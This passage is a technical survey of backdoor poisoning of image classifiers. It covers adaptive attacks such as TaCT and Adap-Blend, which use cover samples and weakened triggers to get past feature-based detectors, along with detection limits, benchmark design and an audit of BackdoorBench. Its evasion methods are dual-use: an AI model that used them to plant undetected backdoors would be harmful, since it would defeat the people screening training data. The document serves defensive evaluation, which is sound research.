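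Distillation also fails against a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in clean images. Lee and colleagues built one by changing only labels. They found a visual pattern that many training images already shared and relabeled those images as the target class. The student's clean training data also contained the pattern, so the student learned the teacher's response to it. After distillation, the student still classified 95% to 99% of triggered images as the target class. The rate fell to zero when the researchers distilled on a 50-class subset of ImageNet that left out the target class.

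## Attacks built with the detector in mind, and the limits of detection

Most tests run a detector against attacks designed before it existed, but a real attacker can read the detector's paper, run its code and adjust the poison until it gets through. This is called an adaptive attack. A high TPR on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a detector would catch an adaptive one. For example, researchers have twice found ways around the assumption behind feature-based detectors.

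### The assumption of separate groups

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Under this assumption, the poisoned and clean images of the target class form two distinct groups in the feature space of a classifier trained on poisoned data, while every other class forms one. Spectral Signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all rely on some version of it.

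Qi and colleagues give two reasons why the groups separate. The network may learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs its response to the object in the picture. Or it may learn unrelated rules for objects and for the trigger, so that nothing in training pushes it to represent the two kinds of image alike. Either way, an attacker can weaken the separation by making the trigger alone a poor predictor of the label.

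### TaCT: a trigger that works on one class

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first measured how much a network relies on the trigger alone. They added a trigger to 200 traffic-sign images from a single class of GTSRB and gave them the target label. These images made up 0.5% of the training set. The trained network then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class.

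Their attack, TaCT, removes this shortcut with cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the same trigger but keep their true labels. The poisoned samples all come from one source class. To fit both kinds of sample, the network has to use the trigger and the object together, so the features of poisoned samples depend less on the trigger. With 2% of GTSRB poisoned and another 1% used as cover samples, the trigger worked on 98.0% of images from the source class and 4.7% of the others.

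Activation clustering could not reliably find the class attacked by TaCT. With its threshold set to catch 95% of attacked classes on GTSRB, it wrongly flagged no clean classes under ordinary attacks, but 77.5% of them under TaCT. SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues built in response, had a false alarm rate of 0.15%.

### Adap-Blend: cover samples from every class

Qi and colleagues found that SCAn and SPECTRE both detected all the TaCT poison on CIFAR-10, then designed two attacks to further reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images. One of these, Adap-Blend, puts a blended trigger on images from all classes, relabels a random half of them as the target class and leaves the rest correctly labelled as cover samples. Because the split is random, the network can't fit it with a simple rule about source classes.

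Cover samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts only a weakened trigger in the training images, varying it from image to image, and then uses the full trigger on the finished model. Adap-Patch applies the same idea to small patches.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples per attack, a poison rate of 0.3%. The network was ResNet-20, and all figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

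| | Blended | TaCT | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defence | 89.0 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| TPR of Spectral Signatures | 53.8 | 62.9 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| TPR of activation clustering | 0.0 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TPR of SCAn | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TPR of SPECTRE | 96.4 | 100.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 5.7 | 1.7 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

Activation clustering and SCAn found none of the Adap-Blend poison, but they also missed all of the plain Blended poison, so their results are weak evidence that Adap-Blend's design matters. SPECTRE's results are much stronger evidence, because it found nearly all of the plain Blended poison and almost none of the Adap-Blend poison. The same contrast appeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but SPECTRE missed both attacks on GTSRB.

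Qi and colleagues also varied the number of cover samples while keeping 150 poisoned samples.

| Cover samples | ASR with no defence | TPR of SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Evading detection makes the attack less effective. Going from 0 to 150 cover samples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12.5 points and made SPECTRE nearly useless, but adding more only weakened the attack further. The attacker can't make up for this by planting much more poison, because both attacks became considerably easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned samples.

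Neural Cleanse, a model-level defence, still worked against one of the attacks, reducing the ASR of Adap-Patch to 2.2%, but it left Adap-Blend at 72.4%. An attack is adaptive only with respect to particular detectors, so a paper that calls an attack "adaptive" should name them.

### The defender moves second

The defender has one lasting advantage against data poisoning, which is being able to choose the network and the training procedure after the attacker has handed over the data and can no longer respond. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), which introduced Confusion Training, calls this the "home field" advantage.

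The choice of network may matter a great deal. In that paper, SPECTRE found 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet-18, compared with 6.9% in the table above. ResNet-18 has about forty times as many parameters as the ResNet-20 that Qi and colleagues used, and it separated the poisoned images from the clean ones more clearly. But SPECTRE also discarded 2.0% of the clean images in the newer test and only 0.5% in the older one, so part of the improvement may come from removing more images. A larger network is also not enough by itself. SPECTRE found none of the poison when Qi and colleagues repeated their test with VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2, whose feature vectors are at least eight times as long as ResNet-20's.

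### How recent detectors do on these attacks

Yang and colleagues included TaCT and Adap-Blend in their comparison. The table gives the TPR in per cent on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in that order.

| Detector | TaCT | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.8 / 100 / 100 | 98.6 / 99.8 / 98.7 |
| AGPD | 95.2 / 0 / 98.0 | 97.0 / 94.2 / 97.7 |
| Confusion Training | 82.7 / 95.2 / 99.5 | 0 / 98.6 / 85.0 |
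| SPECTRE, given the target class and poison count | 91.8 / 85.2 / 89.0 | 83.4 / 17.2 / 56.0 |
| PSBD | 98.2 / 2.8 / 9.0 | 90.4 / 9.6 / 3.0 |
| FLARE | 88.1 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0.2 / 0 |

SCR is the only detector that did well throughout. AGPD had high detection rates on Tiny ImageNet, but its false positive rates were 33% and 36%, so it also discarded about a third of the clean images. SCAn did not identify the poisoned class in any of the six tests, including the three with TaCT, the attack it was designed to stop. It had only 300 trusted images for CIFAR-10, while Tang and colleagues gave it 1,000.

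These results are less reassuring than they look, including those for SCR. TaCT and Adap-Blend were designed to evade older detectors, so they don't show how well a detector published in 2026 would handle an attack designed against it. The version of Adap-Blend tested was also easier to detect than the original, because its CIFAR-10 version used 500 poisoned samples instead of 150. Yang and colleagues required an ASR above 80%, and the original attack reached only 76.5%. A minimum ASR can exclude adaptive attacks that accept a lower success rate to avoid detection.

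### Is a trigger just another feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work in general, even if designers respond to each new attack with a better one, because a trigger can be the same kind of feature as those ordinarily found in a dataset.

They illustrate this with two ImageNet examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on this data were more likely to predict "cat" when other images had a hat added. The second example uses the unmodified training set. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier choose that class. They also cite earlier work in which antlers pushed CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

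Suppose two datasets are identical, with many cats in hats. In one case an attacker added the hats, and in the other the photographers happened to photograph cats in hats. A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them. It can do better only by assuming something about natural images or about attackers, such as latent separability or a limit on the trigger's size. An attacker who knows the assumption can design the attack to violate it.

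### The strongest feature as an alternative

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output of a model on images with a given feature when exactly k training images have that feature. The output here is the margin, which measures how clearly the model prefers an image's given label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

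s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They argue that this assumption is harder to avoid because it follows from the attack's purpose. The model should rarely give triggered images the target label when trained without poison and should do so reliably when trained with all of it, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the trigger first.

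Their detector looks for a group of images that strongly reinforce one another:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For every image z, estimate a weight w(z, i) for each training image i, which says how much including i changes the margin on z.
3. Score a group by how much more its members help one another than outside images help them: strength = average w(z, i) for i inside the group − average w(z, i) for i outside it, averaged over all z in the group.
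4. Start from a random group and keep swapping images in and out as long as the score improves. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
5. Remove the images that appear most often in the resulting groups, usually 10% of the dataset, and retrain.

If the members of a group raise one another's margins by 0.5 on average and outside images raise them by 0.1, the group's strength is 0.4. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned samples form the highest-scoring group if the trigger is strong enough and the weights predict the models' outputs accurately. Finding that group exactly is computationally infeasible, so step 4 only approximates it.

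They tested their method against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, none designed to evade it, and measured how often the model gave triggered images their true label. Against the most effective attack, this accuracy was 10.7% with no defence, 13.3% after Spectral Signatures and 83.7% after their method. Their method kept it at or above 83.1% in all eight tests, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An existing method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks. It assumes that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones.

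One test also revealed a gap in the detector's reasoning. If an attack succeeds, the model's output must rise steeply at some number of poisoned samples, but the detector measures strength, the effect of one more poisoned sample, only at the number in a random half of the data. In one attack with a 5% poison rate, half of the poisoned samples were enough for the model to learn the trigger fully, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. The strength scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, which rose to 0.99 when training used random 30% subsets instead. Khaddaj and colleagues traced the problem by plotting the model's output against the number of poisoned samples, which a defender can't do without knowing which samples are poisoned. A defender also couldn't have predicted the problem from the poison rate, since another attack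 at 5% didn't cause it.

### What the argument leaves possible

The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset and every trigger without assumptions, but it does not show that detection fails against the attacks people actually use. Its best example, the hats, keeps the labels correct, whereas a dirty-label attack labels a horse in a hat "cat", which contradicts the labels of thousands of other images. Relying on that contradiction still requires assuming that most labels match the objects, but this assumption is mild, and a person can check it by looking at the flagged images.

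Trusted images change the problem more fundamentally, because the detector can compare the suspect dataset with them. If 5% of the suspect cats wear hats and none of 1,000 trusted cats do, the difference needs an explanation. But the comparison cannot show whether an attacker caused it, since a new supplier with unusual photographs could produce the same difference.

The rarer a feature is, the more trusted images the comparison needs to judge it. Suppose a natural feature appears in 1% of a class. The chance that 30 trusted images chosen at random from the class all lack it is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so its absence from a set of the size SCR uses is almost no evidence of poisoning. With 1,000 images, the chance is below 0.01%. SCR reduces this problem by looking for a shift that many images share, but a natural subgroup can cause such a shift too.

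Narcissus, an attack whose trigger resembles the target class, is a useful practical test. Pan and colleagues planted 25 Narcissus samples in CIFAR-10. Seven existing detectors each found between 0% and 12% of them. ASSET, which used 1,000 unlabelled trusted images, found 23 of the 25 (92%), and the attack success rate after retraining fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. A trigger that resembles natural features can therefore sometimes be detected. But four of the seven other detectors had the same trusted images, so having such images is not enough to detect the attack.

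At least some detectors can work without a perfectly clean trusted set. SCAn still identified the attacked class when Tang and colleagues contaminated up to 17% of its trusted images.

Detectors still can't catch some natural features that an attacker could exploit. Comparison with clean data won't mark the tennis ball as planted, because nobody planted it. A defender who only wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data can ignore such features. But removing poisoned samples won't stop strangers from using these features to manipulate the classifier, and deleting every image of a deer with antlers would damage it.

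### What a fair adaptive test states

A detector's designers usually run the first adaptive test, and their failure to break their own method is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues made a serious effort with SCAn. Their simulated attacker knew the network's design and training settings. It repeatedly poisoned GTSRB, trained a model, read SCAn's score for the target class and adjusted the trigger to lower that score. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two graphics processors, the score had not fallen meaningfully.

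Qi and colleagues' attacks later got past SCAn without any such search. The earlier search's ten thousand attempts had changed only the trigger's pixels within TaCT, so designers could learn little from them about other kinds of attack. The new attacks changed which images kept their labels and used different triggers in training and afterwards.

For an adaptive test to be informative, its report has to cover four points. Qi and colleagues' test of Adap-Blend against SPECTRE supplies all of them:

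| What to state | Adap-Blend against SPECTRE |
|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge | the detector looks for separate groups in feature space |
| The data the attacker controls | 300 of 50,000 images, half of them with changed labels |
| The ASR the attack keeps | 76.5% with no defence, 69.0% after filtering and retraining |
| The detection rate it faces | 6.9% of the poisoned samples |

A detector can look worse than it is if its low TPR was measured on an attack that no longer works, or better than it is if the attacker knew nothing useful about it. The test also needs the ordinary version of the attack as a control, because if a detector already misses plain Blended, the adaptation didn't cause the failure.

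Yang and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against SCR and report it in an appendix. The average TPR above 99.5% in their abstract covers only the twelve existing attacks. Because they claim that SCR works against unknown attacks, they should report the adaptive result next to that average, with the same four points. The attack should also target SCR's assumptions, especially the assumption that a single class stands out from the rest.

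*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that fall outside SCR's single-target threat model. In these attacks, a single trigger leads to different target classes depending on the image, and the attacker also uses cover samples and weakened training triggers. Mo and colleagues built the attacks to test their own detector, after finding that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch could evade its predecessor. They report precision above 90% and F1 above 85% against every adaptive attack they tried. But the detector screens individual inputs to a trained model, so these scores do not measure how well it would filter a training set.

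## Benchmarks, test settings and whether results carry over

A detector's designers choose the dataset, network, attacks and poison rate for its tests, and each choice can change the result. FLARE found all the BadNets poison in its designers' tests on CIFAR-10, but only 7% of it in another team's. Benchmarks are meant to limit this problem by giving everyone the same attacks, victim models and measures.

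### What BackdoorBench standardises

BackdoorBench is a public benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences on image classifiers. Wu, Chen and colleagues published the first edition in 2022. They ran eight attacks, each with no defence and against each of nine defences, at five poison rates, on four datasets and five networks, for a total of 8,000 combinations.

The expanded edition, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), provides code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Its main experiments test 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and four networks. Testing every combination would give 15,360 results, and Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Some combinations are impossible, such as a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate above 1%.

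The same code prepares the data, plants the poison, trains the victim model, runs the defence and computes the measures. Anyone can also download the poisoned images and victim models. Shared files like these could have narrowed down the causes of the disagreement over FLARE.

BackdoorBench uses five measures. Three are clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class. The other two combine these three. If a defence leaves an ASR of 2% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the model assigns the other 38% of triggered images to classes that are neither the true class nor the attacker's target. All five measures describe the final model, not the filter's detection rate, so the leaderboard can't show how much poisoned data a filter missed.

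### The defence rating

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after) + 1) ÷ 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

| Case | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful defence | 95% → 5% | 93% → 91% | 0.94 |
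| Successful defence that raises accuracy | 95% → 5% | 90% → 93% | 0.95 |
| Ruined model | 95% → 0% | 93% → 10% | 0.56 |
| Complete removal of a weak attack | 30% → 0% | 93% → 93% | 0.65 |

The ruined model scores higher than a model left alone because the formula gives a point of attack success rate the same weight as a point of accuracy. A defence against the weak attack can score at most 0.65, however well it works, so an average over attacks partly reflects how strong the attacks were. The formula also counts any gain in accuracy as zero, which hides an error described below.

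A related measure, the robust improvement rate, uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in attack success rate (ASR). A model that no longer assigns triggered images to the target class but still misclassifies them therefore scores lower than it would if the measure used ASR.

### How the poison rate changes the comparison

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after activation clustering or Spectral Signatures mostly rose with the poison rate, as it did with no defence. Wu and colleagues attribute this to filters missing more poisoned samples when the training data contains more of them.

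After repair by fine-tuning, by contrast, the ASR first rose with the poison rate, then fell sharply at the highest rates. Wu and colleagues examined the label-consistent attack to find out why. With 5% of the data poisoned, the victim model correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for fine-tuning, so it had little left to learn from them. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more. Comparing defences only at 10%, the default in several papers, therefore favours fine-tuning over filtering.

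Anti-Backdoor Learning's results changed even more abruptly. Against the same attack, it isolated 500 images as likely poison. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of those images were poisoned, while at 10%, where the attack alters every image of the target class, all of them were.

In the expanded edition, Wu and colleagues also found an exception to the idea behind that method. The loss on BadNets samples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although the network eventually learned the backdoor well. They suspect that random crops and similar augmentation damaged the small patch. This exception did not appear in the method's original tests, so a detector that relies on early loss could work under one training recipe and fail under another.

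### What 183 papers tested

The review by Abad and colleagues covers defence papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two older defences that many papers use for comparison. A typical paper tests its defence on three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks, and compares it with five or six other defences.

| Practice | Share of papers |
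|---|---|
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Test on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Consider an adaptive attacker | about 58% |
| Publish source code | about 80% |
| Report running time | about 5% |

ImageNet-1K has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% of defences used only MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences were tested on three datasets, so the weaker statement in the table is safer.

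Adaptive attackers appear in about 67% of the security papers and 55% of the AI papers. About 80% of the security papers and 65% of the AI papers report the attack success rate (ASR), but only 39% of the security papers and 48% of the AI papers report clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, readers can't tell whether a classifier with a low ASR still works well on clean images.

BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. SIG, the newest of the five most common, dates from 2019, although Abad and colleagues give its date as 2021. Many defences published in 2025 were therefore tested only against attacks that were at least six years old. SCR was tested against twelve attacks, more than most defences, but on no dataset larger than Tiny ImageNet.

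### The attacks do not carry over either

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with four networks: ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. The last is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, the kind used in most tests. They used poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with unpoisoned data as a control.

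The five attacks included AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern computed to push any image towards the target class. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) with ResNet-18 and no defence.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 51.2% | 84.7% |
| WaNet | 56.4% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| AdvDoor | 5.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
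| Narcissus | 0.1% | 84.0% | 0.7% |

Every attack averaged 80% or less on at least one of the three datasets. Results also varied by network. On CIFAR-100, Blended averaged between 37% and 51% with the three convolutional networks and 99.5% with the vision transformer.

How well some defences worked also depended on the network architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace, which intervenes during training, left an average attack success rate of about 7% with DenseNet-121 and about 51% with the vision transformer.

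### Filters on CIFAR-100

Three of the tested defences filter or select training data. Compatibility clustering groups the training images and filters the dataset before the final training. The table gives the three defences' averages over attacks and networks on CIFAR-100. Its first row, calculated for dirty-label attacks, shows how much of the target class is poisoned.

| | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
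|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of target class | 0% | 33% | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| ASR: Spectral Signatures | 0.6% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| ASR: compatibility clustering | 0.6% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| ASR: Meta-Sift | 0.4% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Clean accuracy: Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| Clean accuracy: compatibility clustering | 69.2% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
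| Clean accuracy: Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.6% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

Attacks get stronger with more poison, so the rise from 41.4% to 95.3% may not mean that Spectral Signatures works at low poison rates and fails at high ones. The 41.4% at the lowest rate may just reflect weak attacks. The published tables don't give the undefended ASR at each rate, but it averaged about 74% over all attacks and networks. The four results for Spectral Signatures average 70%, and the four for compatibility clustering average 74%. This comparison is rough because Narcissus could not run at the higher rates, but it gives little sign that either filter helped.

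The high poisoning rates are also an unfair test of Spectral Signatures. Its guarantee requires poisoned images to be a minority of their class, and the first row shows that this is true only at the 0.5% rate.

### Meta-Sift's opposite results

On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift lowered the ASR but ruined the classifier. On ImageNet-1K, its average clean accuracy was about 71% at every poison rate. Its ASR never exceeded 1.4%, compared with an average of about 74% for undefended models over the three attacks that worked on this dataset. Meta-Sift was the only defence in the study to combine high accuracy with a low ASR on ImageNet-1K.

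Abad and colleagues do not explain the contrast. One likely cause is the size of the clean subset that Meta-Sift selects. If it keeps 5% of CIFAR-100, each class has only 25 images, far too few to train a good network from scratch.

The ImageNet-1K models were probably pretrained on clean images. The completed runs took about an hour and a half on average, and some ImageNet-1K runs ended at a time limit of 10 or 24 hours. Training a vision transformer from scratch on over a million images normally takes much longer. Training on a small selected subset would change a pretrained model little, so the low ASR may be due as much to pretraining as to Meta-Sift's selection. A random subset of the same size would be the obvious control.

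Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and warn that this probably understates how well several of them work. This matters most for Meta-Sift on CIFAR-100, where selecting more images might have restored much of the accuracy. Tuning is less likely to help Spectral Signatures at 5% or 20% poisoning, since no setting makes the poisoned images a minority of their class. However, default settings are closer to what a real defender would use, because tuning a filter on the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

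To measure how much a defence's ASR depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues average its distance from the mean:

spread = (|ASR₁ − m| + |ASR₂ − m| + |ASR₃ − m|) ÷ 3

Here m is the mean of the three ASRs. Values of 10%, 20% and 60% give a mean of 30% and a spread of 20 points. A low spread doesn't show that a defence works, since one that left the ASR at 95% on every dataset would have a spread of zero. The repair method I-BAU was one of the most consistent defences, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K was at most 2.1%.

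### Variation between runs

Two runs with the same settings still differ in their random starting parameters and the order of the images. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. The rest of the study relies on single runs, so small differences in its results are weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

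The attack can vary as much as the defence. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) audited BackdoorBench and trained its WaNet victim model eleven times on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Eight of the models had an attack success rate between 94% and 99%, and the other three had 37%, 64% and 75%. Those three had normal clean accuracy, so only a test with the trigger could reveal that their backdoors were weaker.

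Retraining a classifier after filtering is also a new random run, so a useless filter could appear to cut the ASR from 95% to 37% by luck. If the chance of a weak run is 3 in 11, the chance of three weak runs in a row is about 2%, so even a few repetitions help. Retraining on the unfiltered data the same number of times would show how much of the fall is due to chance.

Results also vary with which images are poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules based on how confident a clean model was about each image. The choice clearly affected the attack success rate at a 1% poison rate but made little difference at 10%. Tests at low poison rates therefore need several random sets of poisoned images as well as several training runs.

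### Running time

Filtering data by training a classifier, examining its features and training a replacement takes at least two training runs, which can be an obstacle on ImageNet-1K, though not on CIFAR-10. In Abad and colleagues' study, compatibility clustering and two other defences did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K and have no results there. Some runs needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

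Spectral Signatures took about as long on clean data as on poisoned data, which makes its running time easy to predict. Some other defences were slower when there was no backdoor to find. Abad and colleagues suggest that these may run extra checks or take longer to converge. They would therefore run slowly most of the time for a defender who screens many clean datasets.

The 2,798 completed runs in their main count took more than 170 days of computing. They call for a shared public list of baseline results partly because few teams have the resources to repeat that for every new defence. Such a list would save work but also pass on any error in the shared settings.

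### A learning rate that never falls

BackdoorBench contains an error of this kind. The learning rate sets the size of each change to a network's parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which lets the parameters settle and improves accuracy. BackdoorBench lowers the rate gradually over 100 epochs for most attacks.

Xu and colleagues found that three attacks in BackdoorBench use a different learning-rate schedule: WaNet; BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image; and Input-Aware, which generates a separate trigger for each image. Their learning rate is set to drop for the first time at epoch 100, but training ends then, so the drop never happens. The attacks' original code places these drops within runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the drops.

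The resulting backdoored classifiers are undertrained. In the public CIFAR results at poison rates up to 5%, these three attacks have the lowest clean accuracy in 30 of 31 comparisons. Fine-tuning the classifiers on clean images continues their training and raises their accuracy. The gain was about three points for WaNet on CIFAR-10, so removing the backdoor seemed to improve the classifier.

The DER hides the problem because it counts gains as zero. In the CIFAR-10 results that Xu and colleagues checked, it did this in 13 of 15 cases for the three undertrained attacks and in none of the 25 cases for five attacks with normal training.

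### The never-poisoned twin

To separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the backdoor, Xu and colleagues trained a twin for each victim. The twin goes through the same attack code with the same schedule and random seed, but with almost no poison, and then through the same defence. Its loss of accuracy is the tare, named after the weight of an empty container:

tare = twin's accuracy before the defence − twin's accuracy after it

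A negative tare means that the defence improved a model with no backdoor. BackdoorBench does not accept a poison rate of zero, so each twin's training set had ten poisoned images out of 50,000, and Xu and colleagues kept a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. Using twins with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

They then swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and left everything else unchanged. The table shows averages over eleven seeds and three repair methods: fine-tuning, NAD, and fine-pruning, which prunes neurons before fine-tuning.

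| Attack | Does the learning rate fall? | Twin's accuracy before repair | Tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | no (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | yes | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets | yes (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets | no | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

When the learning rate fell normally, the accuracy gain on poisoned WaNet victims shrank from about three points to 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero, and all eleven victims learned the backdoor, up from eight. The sign of the accuracy change followed the learning-rate schedule in 131 of 132 combinations of seed and repair. This is strong evidence that the apparent improvement comes from unfinished training rather than from WaNet's warp.

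The learning-rate schedule also affected backdoor removal. The three repairs reduced the BadNets ASR to 5% or less in all 33 runs with a falling learning rate, but in only 15 of 33 without one. A report that lists only the attack and the poison rate would omit this setting.

The error has done limited damage. All defences against one attack start from the same victim model, so its low accuracy hardly changes their ranking. The error does affect comparisons between attacks and claims that a defence doesn't lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite BackdoorBench and found two in which such claims depend on the undertrained victims. One of them, the TSBD paper, reported higher average accuracy with the defence than without it. On the WaNet twin, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the original schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points with the corrected one.

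### What a repair costs

The harm from a repair is usually measured as the victim model's loss of clean accuracy. The table compares this loss with the tare for five defences in BackdoorBench's BadNets test on CIFAR-10, with the normal learning-rate decay.

| Defence | Loss on poisoned victim | Loss on twin (tare) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| ANP | 6.50 points | 2.49 points |
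| SAU | 1.39 points | 2.70 points |
| I-BAU | 3.85 points | 5.70 points |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.39 points | 33.20 points |

SAU, a repair that unlearns misleading images, takes almost twice as many points off the twin as off the victim. Xu and colleagues don't conclude from the 1.31-point difference that removing the backdoor improved the model by that much, because the twins started about two points higher than the victims, which may explain part of the difference.

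The accuracy a model loses to a defense also depends on how much clean data the defender has. On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had clean images equal to 1% of the training set, and by 0.28 points with the full set. Accuracy losses are therefore not comparable between papers in which defenders have different amounts of clean data.

ANP has a further advantage in BackdoorBench because the benchmark's code chooses how many neurons to prune by measuring the attack success rate on the test images, which a real defender couldn't do. When Xu and colleagues chose the number without looking at the attack success rate, the tare rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

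### Which of these findings apply to filtering

Most of the audit concerns repairs. A classifier retrained after filtering does not inherit the victim's poor training, but that poor training can still distort a comparison between the two. If the victim trained without a falling learning rate and the filtered classifier trained with one, the comparison would wrongly credit the filter with a gain of up to 2.7 points on WaNet. Both classifiers should use the same learning-rate schedule.

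Xu and colleagues did not test dataset-level detectors, so the schedule's effect on detection rates is unknown. The schedule could affect feature-based detectors, since an undertrained network may represent the trigger less clearly.

The twin has a direct equivalent for filters:

cost on clean data = accuracy after training on all the clean data − accuracy after filtering and retraining

SCR did not reduce accuracy on its three unpoisoned datasets because it removed nothing. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues report an average accuracy of 79.9% without a defence and 69.1% with Spectral Signatures, a loss of about 11 points if the same runs finished in both cases. Spectral Signatures always removes images, and CIFAR-100's classes have few to spare, with only 500 each.

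Among the defences in the audit, Anti-Backdoor Learning is closest to a dataset-level method. When the training data contains no poison, it makes the network unlearn clean images. This ruined 41 of the 50 twins in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. In Abad and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, however, networks trained with it reached 79.9% accuracy, the same as with no defence. The datasets differ, but such a large disagreement suggests that the two implementations behave differently on clean data. Anyone relying on the method would need to test their own implementation on clean data.

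Xu and colleagues also give a formula for a defender who doesn't know whether there was an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, then:

expected cost = (1 − p) × cost on clean data + p × cost on poisoned data

Anti-Backdoor Learning's reported loss is 33.20 points when the training data is clean and 9.39 points when it is poisoned. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 × 33.20 + 0.1 × 9.39 = 30.8 points. The loss on poisoned data, which benchmarks usually report, contributes less than one point of that.

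### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy can hide losses in single classes after a repair, as it can after filtering. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports that a repair called D3 reduced the attack success rate of an Input-Aware backdoor on CIFAR-100 to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. In each of three repetitions, however, the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points.

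The change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in all classes, weighted by their number of test images. Gains can therefore cancel losses. If one class gains 25 points and another loses 25, the average doesn't move. The paper measures only the losses:

loss of class c = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair)

It then reports the largest loss and a summary of the upper end of the distribution. The affected classes varied between repairs and were not always the target class, so checking only the target class can miss the damage.

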